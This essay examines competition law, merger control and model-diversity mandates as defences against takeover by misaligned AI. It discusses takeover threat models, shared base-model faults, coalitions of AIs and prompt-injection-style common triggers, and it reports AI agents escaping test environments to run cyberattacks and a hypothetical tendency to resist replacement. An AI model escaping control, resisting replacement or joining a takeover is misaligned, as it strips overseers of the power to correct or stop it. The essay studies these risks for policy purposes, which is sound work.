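# Antitrust and Model-Diversity Rules as AI Safety Policy

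## What a fragmented AI economy is and why it might be safer

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, restricts mergers, cartels and the abuse of market power. Model-diversity rules would require organisations that do important work with artificial intelligence to use models that differ from one another. Both could matter for AI safety. AI systems may come to do most of the work in an economy, and some may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Some people hope that a misaligned AI would find it harder to take over an economy run by many different systems from rival firms than one run by a single system. In a takeover, AI systems gain so much control that people can no longer correct them or switch them off.

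Fragmentation means dividing automated work among AI systems that differ in owner, provider or base model. A provider is a firm that supplies AI models to other firms and to governments. A base model is a trained model on which developers build many products, all of which inherit its faults. The opposite of fragmentation among base models is monoculture, where many organisations depend on the same model or on models that behave alike.

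Three kinds of policy could keep the work divided. Competition law can block mergers between AI developers and punish conduct that drives rivals out of the market. A diversity mandate requires systems that do the same critical job, such as balancing an electricity grid, to run on different models. A concentration limit imposes a cap, surcharge or duty when too much activity depends on one provider.

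Economics may hinder all three. If AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two or more can, the law has to work against the industry's cost structure. Fast followers, developers that match the leading model some months later at much lower cost, make the market more competitive.

### How dependence on people restrains an AI

Today's AI systems cannot keep themselves running. They need electricity from grids that people operate and repair, and they run on graphics processing units, chips that last about five to seven years and come from one of the world's most complicated supply chains. A few firms dominate each step of that chain, and much of the know-how is held by engineers who learned it on the job. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, makes these points in an essay responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer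 on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI that killed everyone early on would lose its power supply and its source of new chips, and so would probably doom itself too.

Even a very capable AI that worked out how to run power stations and chip plants on its own would be relying on untested skills to survive. If it practised first, people would have a better chance of noticing, since a working semiconductor plant is much harder to hide than a dishonest answer. It could also coerce or persuade the engineers, but it would then need the cooperation of many people scattered across the world. These risks might not deter an AI that did not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that a system without long-term goals also has less reason to seize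 control, though it concedes that murder-suicide occurs among humans.

It is less clear how long the restraint would hold. One reader commented on the essay that its author had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed partial ways around it. Some are easy to think of. If homes and factories stopped using power, existing stocks of fuel and spare parts would last the data centres far longer. An AI could also act before it had a chip plant, provided it had good odds of building one later. The reader agreed that the AI would need a habitable Earth for at least some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

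A second weakness is that AI systems that need people have a reason to keep them alive and working, but could still rule them. Human control is protected by people's ability to withhold something, whether by striking, cutting the power, or refusing delivery.

Automation erodes that ability. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed as a milestone the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra then debated the date with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars. Cotra thought the milestone more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave a median of 50 years, less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

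Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots lack good enough minds, and that general progress in AI should fix this. Lee points to their hands, battery life and repair bills, and to the unwritten knowledge of technicians in Taiwanese chip plants. He recalls writing six years earlier that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has since grown a good deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. But Lee also expects that, a decade or more before robots can replace people, an AI could in theory take over and run a whole society through human workers wearing cameras and earpieces, if the workers put up with it.

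Cotra and Lee both accept that removing the bottleneck would be profitable. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Cotra expects strong economic pressure to expand production and to train AI systems on the tasks that limit it. Lee doubts that replacing workers would speed up an existing plant much, though he agrees that more plants would be profitable. If Cotra is right, firms will remove the restraint in the ordinary course of raising output, even if no AI plots to remove it.

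### From one system to many

Suppose most work has been automated, and copies of a single model run the power stations, chip plants and freight. If the model is misaligned, its goals govern all of that work, and it doesn't depend on anyone else. Having many AI workers offers no protection if they are all copies of one model, because they are effectively one system. *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts from a single AI system of roughly human ability and argues that such AIs could come to outnumber people and would have the advantage if they coordinated against them.

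If several different models share the work, a misaligned one still needs electricity, parts and transport from systems that do not share its goals. The dependence argument then applies again, with other AIs in the role people used to have. To take over, the misaligned system needs enough of the others to fail as well or to join it. This is the core of the safety case for fragmentation, and it holds only if the remaining systems still serve people and can refuse or stop the misaligned one.

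How fragmented an AI economy is depends on whether we count owners, AI providers or base models. Suppose a thousand separately owned haulage companies use AI agents to plan routes, order fuel and bargain with customers. Four rival providers each supply 250 of the companies, but all four use the same openly published base model, adjusted a little for the trade. The industry has a thousand parts when counted by owner, four by provider and one by base model. If that model misreads a certain kind of instruction, or has picked up a hidden tendency to resist replacement, every fleet has the same problem.

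Division among owners determines who gives the orders and keeps the profits. Division among providers limits how many customers one firm can cut off, or whose systems it can change overnight with an update. Only division among base models addresses the faults and goals that systems inherit from them. Competition law works mostly on owners and providers, concentration limits on providers, and diversity mandates on models. A competition authority could keep all thousand hauliers and all four providers independent and still leave them relying on the same base model.

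### Common faults and coalitions

Two different things could undermine the safety of a fragmented economy. One is a common fault, meaning a defect that several systems share, so that one trigger makes them fail together. The systems don't need to communicate or plan anything. In the haulage example, a line of hostile text on a popular freight website might cause every company's agents to go wrong on the same morning, because they all read the page and have the same weakness.

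A coalition of AIs is a group of separate AI systems acting together against human interests. Its members could have different base models and be misaligned in different ways, yet still gain by cooperating, much as states with incompatible aims sometimes ally against a third. Whether AIs would do so is disputed. Price collusion is a separate problem, because two pricing programs that keep petrol expensive cheat motorists but do not threaten human control.

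The remedies also differ. Using different base models makes a common fault less likely, but may do little to stop systems that can negotiate from working together. Limiting communication between systems makes it harder for them to act as a coalition, but doesn't address a flaw they all have even without communicating.

### The arithmetic of five systems

Fragmentation can reduce the risk of harms that require several misaligned systems, but it can also increase the risk of harms that require only one. Suppose five systems share the work equally and each has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The 10% is only for illustration; nobody knows the real figure. The chance that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance that at least three are misaligned is (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%. The chance that all five are misaligned is 0.1⁵, or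 0.001%. If one system did all the work, the chance would be 10% in all three cases.

| Misaligned systems needed for the harm | One system does all the work | Five independent systems share it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10% | 41% |
| At least two | 10% | 8.1% |
| At least three | 10% | 0.86% |
| All five | 10% | 0.001% |

Fragmentation therefore reduces the risk of harm that requires many misaligned systems, but increases the risk of harm that one can cause alone. A system that could design and release a dangerous pathogen unaided falls in the first row, where using five systems instead of one about quadruples the risk. If two systems out of five are enough, as in the second row, dividing the work lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8%. The average share of work done by misaligned systems is 10% under either arrangement, but dividing the work changes how often that share is large.

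The result also depends on how likely each system is to be misaligned. If that chance is 60%, the chance that at least three of the five are misaligned is 68%, which is higher than the 60% risk with a single system. If misalignment is likely by default, fragmentation therefore offers little protection unless a takeover needs nearly all the systems.

It also matters how evenly the work is divided. If one system does 60% of the work and four others do 10% each, misaligned systems do most of the work exactly when the large one is misaligned, regardless of the other four, so the risk is back to 10%.

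The way work is divided among the models also matters. If five models each run one essential sector, such as the grid or freight, any one of them could halt the whole economy. That economy therefore belongs in the first row of the table, even though it looks divided. If each sector instead splits its work among all five models, the others can cover for one that fails, provided they have spare capacity.

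The most generous assumption is that the systems fail independently. Errors are correlated when different models make them on the same inputs more often than chance would produce, and misalignment may be correlated in the same way. If the five systems always failed together, every figure in the right-hand column would return to 10%.

### Living with a misaligned minority

At 41%, we have to expect at least one bad system in a fragmented economy, and the economy has to be able to tolerate it. Human societies similarly contain a fair number of criminals but remain mostly safe, because the rest of the population is larger and can act against them. The comparison holds for AI if defence is at least roughly as strong as attack, but a well-behaved majority is not much help if one attacker can do enormous damage before anyone responds.

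The size of the leader's advantage also matters. If the most capable system is only a few months ahead, it may beat any single rival but still lose to several acting together. Developers can also study a system that went wrong, correct the next one and replace the first, whereas a mistake in a system that already controls everything may be impossible to undo.

Competition may erode this protection over time. Systems that spend some effort on human interests could lose ground to systems that spend all of it on growth, which could then grow from a minority into a majority. The five-system calculation covers a single point in time, so it does not account for this change.

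### Who makes the safety case

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have come closest to proposing limits on concentration among AIs for safety reasons, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For example, one agent gathers company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses them to produce a financial report that none could have produced alone. They worry that a group of such agents could outcompete the rest of the market and use the resources it gained to resist correction.

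Tomašev and colleagues recommend that no agent, group of agents or owner of agents should amass outsized power and computing capacity. They suggest taxing excessive accumulation and further inspecting agents that seek power, and they call for research into how existing safeguards against centralisation could become "protocols to maintain diversity". Their main aim is safety, with economic inequality as a second concern. However, these measures would apply to agents inside a controlled virtual market and would not split up AI companies. The proposal also sets no threshold for what counts as outsized.

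Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of aligning one opaque mind. They offer no experimental evidence for this, and the argument assumes the logs, verified identities and emergency brakes that the rest of their framework would supply. They also point out that agents copied from one base model can coordinate more easily, which helps productivity but makes the agents less reliable as checks on each other. And they concede that a central body enforcing the rules could be captured by powerful people or by the patchwork of agents.

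*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses constitutional theory to consider how power should be divided. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that each of the four check the others. It argues that, just as antitrust keeps firms from monopolising markets, other arrangements should keep AI from becoming the only decision-maker in any field. One such arrangement is competition between open-source, public and private AI development. The paper pairs these dispersed checks with central ones, including oversight bodies that can demand documents, because, it argues, dispersed systems cope badly with sudden shocks.

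Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues aim for democratic legitimacy and a balance of power, and stopping a takeover by a misaligned AI is at most part of that aim. The balance they describe is mainly between AI and human actors, so we can learn little from it about whether one AI would check another. They leave open whether models with different training would end up using power in similar ways, a question that anyone making the safety case for fragmentation needs to answer.

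Very few authors propose antitrust specifically as a defence against AI takeover. Some who favour antitrust for AI mention the danger but argue for enforcement on other grounds. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, lists "rogue takeover by autonomous machines" among the risks of AI in *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* (Bloomberg Law, 2024). He then argues that enforcement would benefit consumers and national security, and that competition would produce safer products.

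von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, writes for the anti-monopoly side; he is a director at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank. He warns that concentration exposes critical industries and public services to single points of failure, among them "algorithms gone rogue", which is close to the idea of a common fault. Yet his main concern is the economic and political power of large technology firms, and he regards talk of human extinction as a distraction that helps them escape regulation.

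Concern about catastrophe can lead to the opposite policy. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* points out that antitrust law usually objects to horizontal integration, in which firms making the same product combine, and tolerates vertical integration, in which a firm absorbs its suppliers or customers. That makes sense when faster progress is good for everyone. But if a technology might destroy humanity, the essay argues, faster progress could be bad, and the law should let rivals combine while preventing them from absorbing their suppliers or customers, so that they stay dependent on other companies.

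## How competition law could keep AI developers separate

Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have four main tools for keeping companies apart. They can block mergers, act against firms that abuse a dominant position, seek a break-up or limits on a firm's conduct, and enforce rules that apply before anyone has shown harm. The laws behind these tools are meant to protect competition, so they keep AI developers separate only where separation also serves buyers or gives rivals a fair chance.

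| Law | What triggers it | What the authority must prove | How long it takes | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control (Clayton Act, section 7) | A purchase of shares or assets | The deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly | 30 days, or around a year for an in-depth review | A court order blocking the deal, a sale of assets, or promises about conduct |
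| EU Merger Regulation | A change of control between firms above set turnovers | The deal would significantly impede effective competition | 25 working days, plus 90 to 125 for an in-depth review | A ban, or approval with conditions |
| Sherman Act, section 2 (US) | Conduct by a firm with monopoly power, or close to it | Monopoly power, and conduct that won or kept it by excluding rivals | Often five years or more | Orders on conduct, or a break-up |
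| Article 102 of the EU treaty | Conduct by a dominant firm | Dominance, and abuse of it | Several years | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, orders on conduct, rarely a break-up |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A platform's size and number of users | That the firm is a "gatekeeper", and later that it broke a listed rule | 45 working days to designate the firm, then six months for it to comply | Fines of up to 10% of turnover, 20% for repeat breaches, and in the last resort a break-up |

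### Merger control

In the United States, a company planning an acquisition worth more than about $134 million (the 2026 figure) must usually notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait, normally for 30 days. An agency with doubts can issue a "second request", a demand for documents that extends the wait until the companies have complied. To block the deal, the agency has to persuade a judge. The FTC used to bring some of these cases before its own administrative judges as well, but now goes only to the federal courts, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson: Don't Fight New Fed. Courts Merger Policy*. The European Commission can ban a merger itself, and the companies can then appeal.

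Few deals receive that much attention. US agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal year 2025, for about 2.1% of reported deals, and took 18 enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. Review became lighter in 2026. In February a federal court in Texas struck down a notification form that had required companies to disclose more about their deals, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). In July the Justice Department brought back a shorter procedure for some second requests, in which companies first hand over a small set of priority documents, according to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026).

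The European Commission has published draft merger guidelines that give more weight to efficiencies (the savings or improvements a merger might bring), according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. If the Commission adopts the guidelines, two AI developers seeking to merge could more easily argue that pooling their chips and researchers would produce better models.

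Authorities usually start by measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from near zero, when there are many small firms, to 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. If four AI providers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the index rises to 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

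Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats the guidelines as current in its review of the third quarter of 2026. The merger in the example is well over both thresholds, but the companies could try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that new competitors would soon enter the market.

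The purchase of a small developer can fall below the threshold. If the provider with 40% buys a laboratory with 1%, the index rises by only 80, and the presumption does not apply. The agencies could still object on other grounds, such as the loss of a future competitor, but they would have to prove that the laboratory was likely to become one. The laboratory could matter for safety despite its small sales, because it may own one of the few base models trained independently of the leaders.

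### What the index misses

The index counts sellers, so two firms that run the same base model count as two. In the earlier example of a thousand haulage companies, four providers and one shared base model, the answer depends entirely on what we count:

| What we count | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage companies | 1,000 with 0.1% each | 10 |
| Providers | 4 with 25% each | 2,500 |
| Base models | 1 with 100% | 10,000 |

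A competition authority reviewing a merger between two of the providers would work from the middle row. It would find that the deal raised the index by 1,250 and would probably try to stop it, although there would be one base model with or without the merger. The opposite mistake, overlooking the loss of a base model, is more worrying. Suppose four providers each had their own base model, and one dropped its model and licensed a rival's instead. The industry would lose a quarter of its base models, but the index would stay at 2,500 because no companies had merged and the provider had kept its customers.

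Separate base models may also rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier, as Marciniak, a University of Gdańsk researcher who writes about human rights in the EU, points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). He recommends looking at the whole network of dependencies instead of a single market for models. He worries that people and institutions come to depend on companies they cannot question or leave, but mapping these dependencies would also help find the points where many AI systems could stop at once.

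### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The largest test of merger control in AI so far is Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers download open models and datasets. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to pay about $12.93 billion. Roughly $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

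Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would barely change the concentration index because the companies mostly sell different things. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the Justice Department has instead asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV). Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger can be illegal if it creates a firm able to limit access to something its rivals need. The department would have to show that Nvidia would have both the ability and the incentive to limit access, for example by making models tuned for competing chips harder to find.

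Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' models, clouds and chips. The Justice Department has not sued, and its questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The outcome matters for fragmentation because a company that controls where developers find base models can influence which ones they build on. That influence could gradually reduce variety, which is harder to prove in court than a refusal to host a rival's models.

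### Partnerships that are not mergers

AI developers also become linked without a takeover. In 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Keith (2026) writes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the inquiry aimed to learn how these partnerships affect competition.

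In January 2025, FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of their partners' revenue or profits, along with varying rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change clouds, limit rivals' access to chips and engineers, and give the investors sensitive technical information. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or order any changes.

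These findings make it harder to count independent developers. Google sells its own Gemini models and has a financial interest in Anthropic, but a concentration index would count the two as separate competitors unless the authority decided that the stake gave Google control or influence. Their base models may still be quite different. A shared investor makes it easier for one company to put pressure on both developers, but it does not by itself give their models the same faults.

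Companies can also hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the company. The start-up still exists legally but may stop developing models. US agencies have begun examining such deals, according to Mondaq, and the Justice Department has examined Nvidia's licensing agreement with the chip start-up Groq. To preserve independent base models, merger law will have to cover such deals.

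### Cases against abuse of dominance

Merger control can't stop a developer that grows without buying other companies. Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but it applies to such a developer only if it has done something wrong. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required proof that a company had monopoly power and had wilfully acquired or maintained it, rather than growing through a better product, business skill or luck. To find monopoly power, US courts usually look for a market share of roughly two thirds or more and barriers that keep rivals out. EU courts presume dominance at a lower share, 50%, but Article 102 of the EU treaty likewise forbids only the abuse of a dominant position.

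A company that took over all automated work because its model was the best and cheapest would therefore break neither law. This leaves a large gap in the protection these laws could give, because the economy would then depend on one system.

Both laws can apply to a company that uses its power in one market to gain power in another. Google may be such a company. In late 2026 it said that pupils using its classroom software could use its search engine only if their schools also accepted its AI. Three members of Congress then asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate, according to the Hindustan Times' *New York: Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*. Google says it cannot take AI out of its search products. To win under section 2, the authorities would have to show that Google's condition harmed competition, not just that schools disliked it. If they could, removing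 the condition would also keep schools from ending up with one model without having chosen it.

Such cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had maintained an illegal monopoly. He decided on remedies in September 2025, and both sides appealed early in 2026. The European Commission's case against Google over shopping search began in 2010, led to a fine in 2017, and ended in the EU's highest court in 2024. AI developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time.

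The Commission can act sooner through interim measures, which are temporary orders made while a case continues. It needs strong preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In the first half of 2026 it used this rare power against Meta, in what Mondaq describes as its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI. The case arose from Meta's decision to exclude rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's tools for businesses. Such orders can keep a competitor in business until the main decision, if the authority notices the problem in time.

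### Break-ups and conduct orders

After winning a case, an authority can ask for a structural remedy, which changes who owns what, or a conduct remedy, which sets rules for how a company behaves. US officials have generally preferred structural remedies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, argued in 2025 that conduct remedies are often hard to enforce and can turn the agency into a permanent monitor of individual firms (Mondaq, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, second-quarter edition, 2026). More recently, both federal antitrust agencies have shown some willingness to accept conduct remedies again.

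That edition also describes a conduct remedy that an AI regulator might copy. In 2018 the defence company Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, the largest supplier of solid rocket motors, which competing missile makers also needed. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that Northrop keep selling motors to its competitors and put a firewall between the motor business and the rest of the company. A similar order could require a chip designer or cloud company that bought an AI developer to keep serving other developers and to protect their secrets.

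The Google search case shows how courts weigh the two kinds of remedy when AI is involved. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and, until March 2025, its investments in AI companies. In *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, written before the ruling, Corrigan (2025) supported the sale of Chrome because it could stop Google from extending its search monopoly into AI. Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted an AI industry that was more innovative, more resilient and easier to govern. He mentioned the risks of "digital monocultures", but in the context of supply disruptions and technological surprises.

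Judge Mehta refused to order the sale. Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search products and its Gemini app, and required Google to share some search data with qualified competitors for six years. Google may still pay to be a default option, though a later order limits those contracts to one year. The judge chose a milder remedy partly because he thought well-funded new AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than earlier search rivals had been.

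The ban on exclusive contracts helps fragmentation because it leaves phone makers and browser companies free to offer a different assistant beside Gemini. The effect of sharing data is harder to judge, because it may help more companies survive but may also make their products behave more alike, since they would be built on the same data. An order to license a leading model to competitors would take this further, because there would be more sellers but they would all sell the same base model.

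Even a break-up might not add a new base model. If a court split a developer with 40% of the market into two companies with 20% each, the concentration index in the four-provider example would fall from 3,000 to 2,200. But both companies would presumably keep a copy of the original model, so they would start with the same faults and possibly the same unintended goals. Their models would diverge only as they trained new ones. A court that wanted diversity sooner would have to give the companies different models or require one of them to train a new one from scratch, and competition law gives it little reason to do either.

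Courts rarely order break-ups. A judge ordered one for Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year. The telephone company AT&T did split up in 1984, ten years after the Justice Department sued.

### Rules set in advance

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids much of this delay because the European Commission does not have to define a market or prove that conduct harmed competition. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain numerical tests. These include a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of rules. For example, they may not rank their own products above competitors' in search results, and they must let users change certain default settings. They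 must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies, including those too small for ordinary merger review.

The act covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The list the EU adopted in 2022 does not include AI models themselves. A chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, but a company that sold a base model only to other businesses could remain outside the law while thousands of products depended on it. Even for the services it covers, the act requires gatekeepers to treat competitors fairly but does not require those competitors to differ from one another, so a phone that offered five assistants built on one base model could comply.

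The Commission published its first full review of the act in the first half of 2026. Britain has a related system in force, in which its competition authority designates powerful digital companies and writes rules for each. This approach might suit AI better than a fixed list of duties, because the authority could add a duty without new legislation, though it would still need to justify the duty on competition grounds.

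### Whether a court may count catastrophic risk

If the Justice Department opposed a merger between two AI developers partly because one misaligned model would then run most of the economy, a US court would probably not count that danger as a harm to competition. But a merger can be illegal because it leads to worse quality, less innovation or less choice, as well as higher prices, and safety can be an aspect of quality. If hospitals chose between two AI providers partly on how reliable their systems were, a merger that ended this rivalry could harm the hospitals in a way that courts recognise. The loss of an independent second supplier could also count as a harm if customers testified that they bought from both companies as insurance.

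An AI takeover would harm everybody, including people who never bought an AI product. Buyers may be happy with a merged AI company until a takeover happens. Courts ask whether a merger weakens competition in a market, and a risk that customers ignore when they choose a supplier does not easily fit that question.

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to offer dangerously cheap work, and that bridges and buildings might fail as a result. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had settled in the Sherman Act that competition serves the public, so anyone who thinks an industry is an exception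 has to ask Congress for an exemption.

The ruling doesn't directly forbid the argument for fragmentation, because the engineers wanted less competition for the sake of safety and supporters of fragmentation want more. But its reasoning suggests that courts will consider only the effects on competition and leave wider judgements about public safety to legislators. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court similarly refused to accept broader social or economic benefits as a justification for an anticompetitive merger. Courts could also reject safety as a justification for AI companies acting together. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

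A merger of leading AI developers might well fail the ordinary competition test, in which case regulators could block it without considering catastrophic risk. New law would matter where a deal threatened model diversity but not competition. Legislators have added similar grounds for reviewing mergers in other industries. Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 lets ministers intervene in a merger to protect media plurality, and since 2010 US banking regulators have had to consider whether a bank merger would endanger the stability of the financial system.

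An equivalent law for AI could require the authority to consider how many independent base models would remain and how much critical work would depend on each. It would need a way to trace which products descend from which model, and it would have to cover licences and hiring deals as well as purchases. It would also have to say what happens when keeping developers separate conflicts with making them more careful, for instance when a careful developer wants to buy a careless one. The essay *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* proposes letting rivals combine to slow dangerous progress, so legislators worried about catastrophe could also write the opposite rule.

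### The FTC's safety inquiry

The FTC can already investigate dangerous AI under a law other than competition law. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an inquiry, opened that summer, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

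The FTC's investigation of AI developers rests on its power over unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This is a consumer protection power, although the same section of the FTC Act also bans unfair methods of competition. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Deception requires a misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers. These tests help to explain why the agency has asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards, a request reported in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

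The FTC sent the two companies demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could be expensive and could require changes to its models' design.

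In principle, this law can address harm from a misaligned system more directly than antitrust can, because the FTC has to prove the injury itself. But it applies to each company's conduct, so the FTC could order every developer to improve its safeguards and the economy could still depend on one base model. Ferguson has also said that companies must answer for harm from their chatbots, and that logs showed the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. If that remains the agency's view, it is more likely to ask what a company told its agents to do than what goals the agents had acquired.

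### Proposals to act earlier, and the case for waiting

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that ordinary antitrust will be too slow for AI. Lawsuits deal with one company's conduct at a time, often after years of delay, and US courts have narrowed several relevant doctrines over the past 40 years. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find the first two highly concentrated. By their figures, Nvidia designs between 80 and 95% of the graphics processors used for AI, and three companies dominate cloud computing. They also argue that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, which would make concentration likely to return.

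Governments could regulate AI with the kinds of laws that the United States developed for railways, telephones and other networks. Structural separation would stop one company from operating at several levels of the industry, such as cloud computing and models. Equal-access rules would make a cloud company offer the same terms to every developer, and interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch. Governments could also supply computing power themselves or support user-owned cooperatives. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* presents the aims as competition, innovation, resilience, security and representative democracy.

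These proposals would promote fragmentation to different degrees. Easier switching would let a power company replace a faulty model or keep a second one ready. Public computing power could let universities or small companies train their own base models. Price regulation, another tool that Narechania and Sitaraman take from utility law, would do much less because it limits what a monopoly can charge but leaves the monopoly in place.

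The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued the opposite in a commentary published while Lina Khan chaired the FTC. It said that a new product often gives its inventor a brief monopoly, which ends when competitors catch up. It noted that some two decades earlier, headlines had called early internet companies uncatchable monopolies, yet competitors soon caught them. Regulators who intervene early may therefore target the wrong company, discourage investment, and even protect early firms from later competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated this objection, arguing that the industry's structure changes more slowly than its products. That seems right for chips and cloud computing but is less convincing for models, which Sitaraman himself describes as a more competitive part of the industry.

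The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes more detailed proposals for separation in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. It suggests keeping cloud companies out of the market for base models, or requiring large technology companies to sell their cloud businesses. It would also consider stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would affect Nvidia's backing of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and clear rules against companies favouring their own products. The institute says these measures target the abuse of dominance in the AI supply chain and the energy sector.

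The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* objects that minority investments, partnerships and cloud agreements often help new developers compete. It cites a 2024 paper by Jonathan Barnett, who argues that regulators are starting to presume harm and make companies prove their innocence before there is enough evidence either way. The center also points out that several companies still compete in AI, and that the most visible consumer product came from OpenAI, not an established technology giant. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew with money and computing power from the companies that AI Now wants to keep separate from AI developers.

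Strict separation between cloud companies and AI developers could leave fewer base models than there are now, which is a serious objection if the goal is fragmentation. If the law had barred cloud companies from investing in developers, Anthropic and OpenAI might have been more independent, or they might have been unable to train competitive models. If Google had to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, it might sell Gemini to an owner with less money to spend on it.

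The preference for waiting also rests on an assumption about which mistakes are worse. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that if a court wrongly allows a monopoly, high prices will attract competitors who eventually wear it down, but if a court wrongly forbids a useful practice, the public may lose the practice for years. This reasoning works for prices but not for a takeover by a misaligned AI, since no competitor would be left to correct the mistake.

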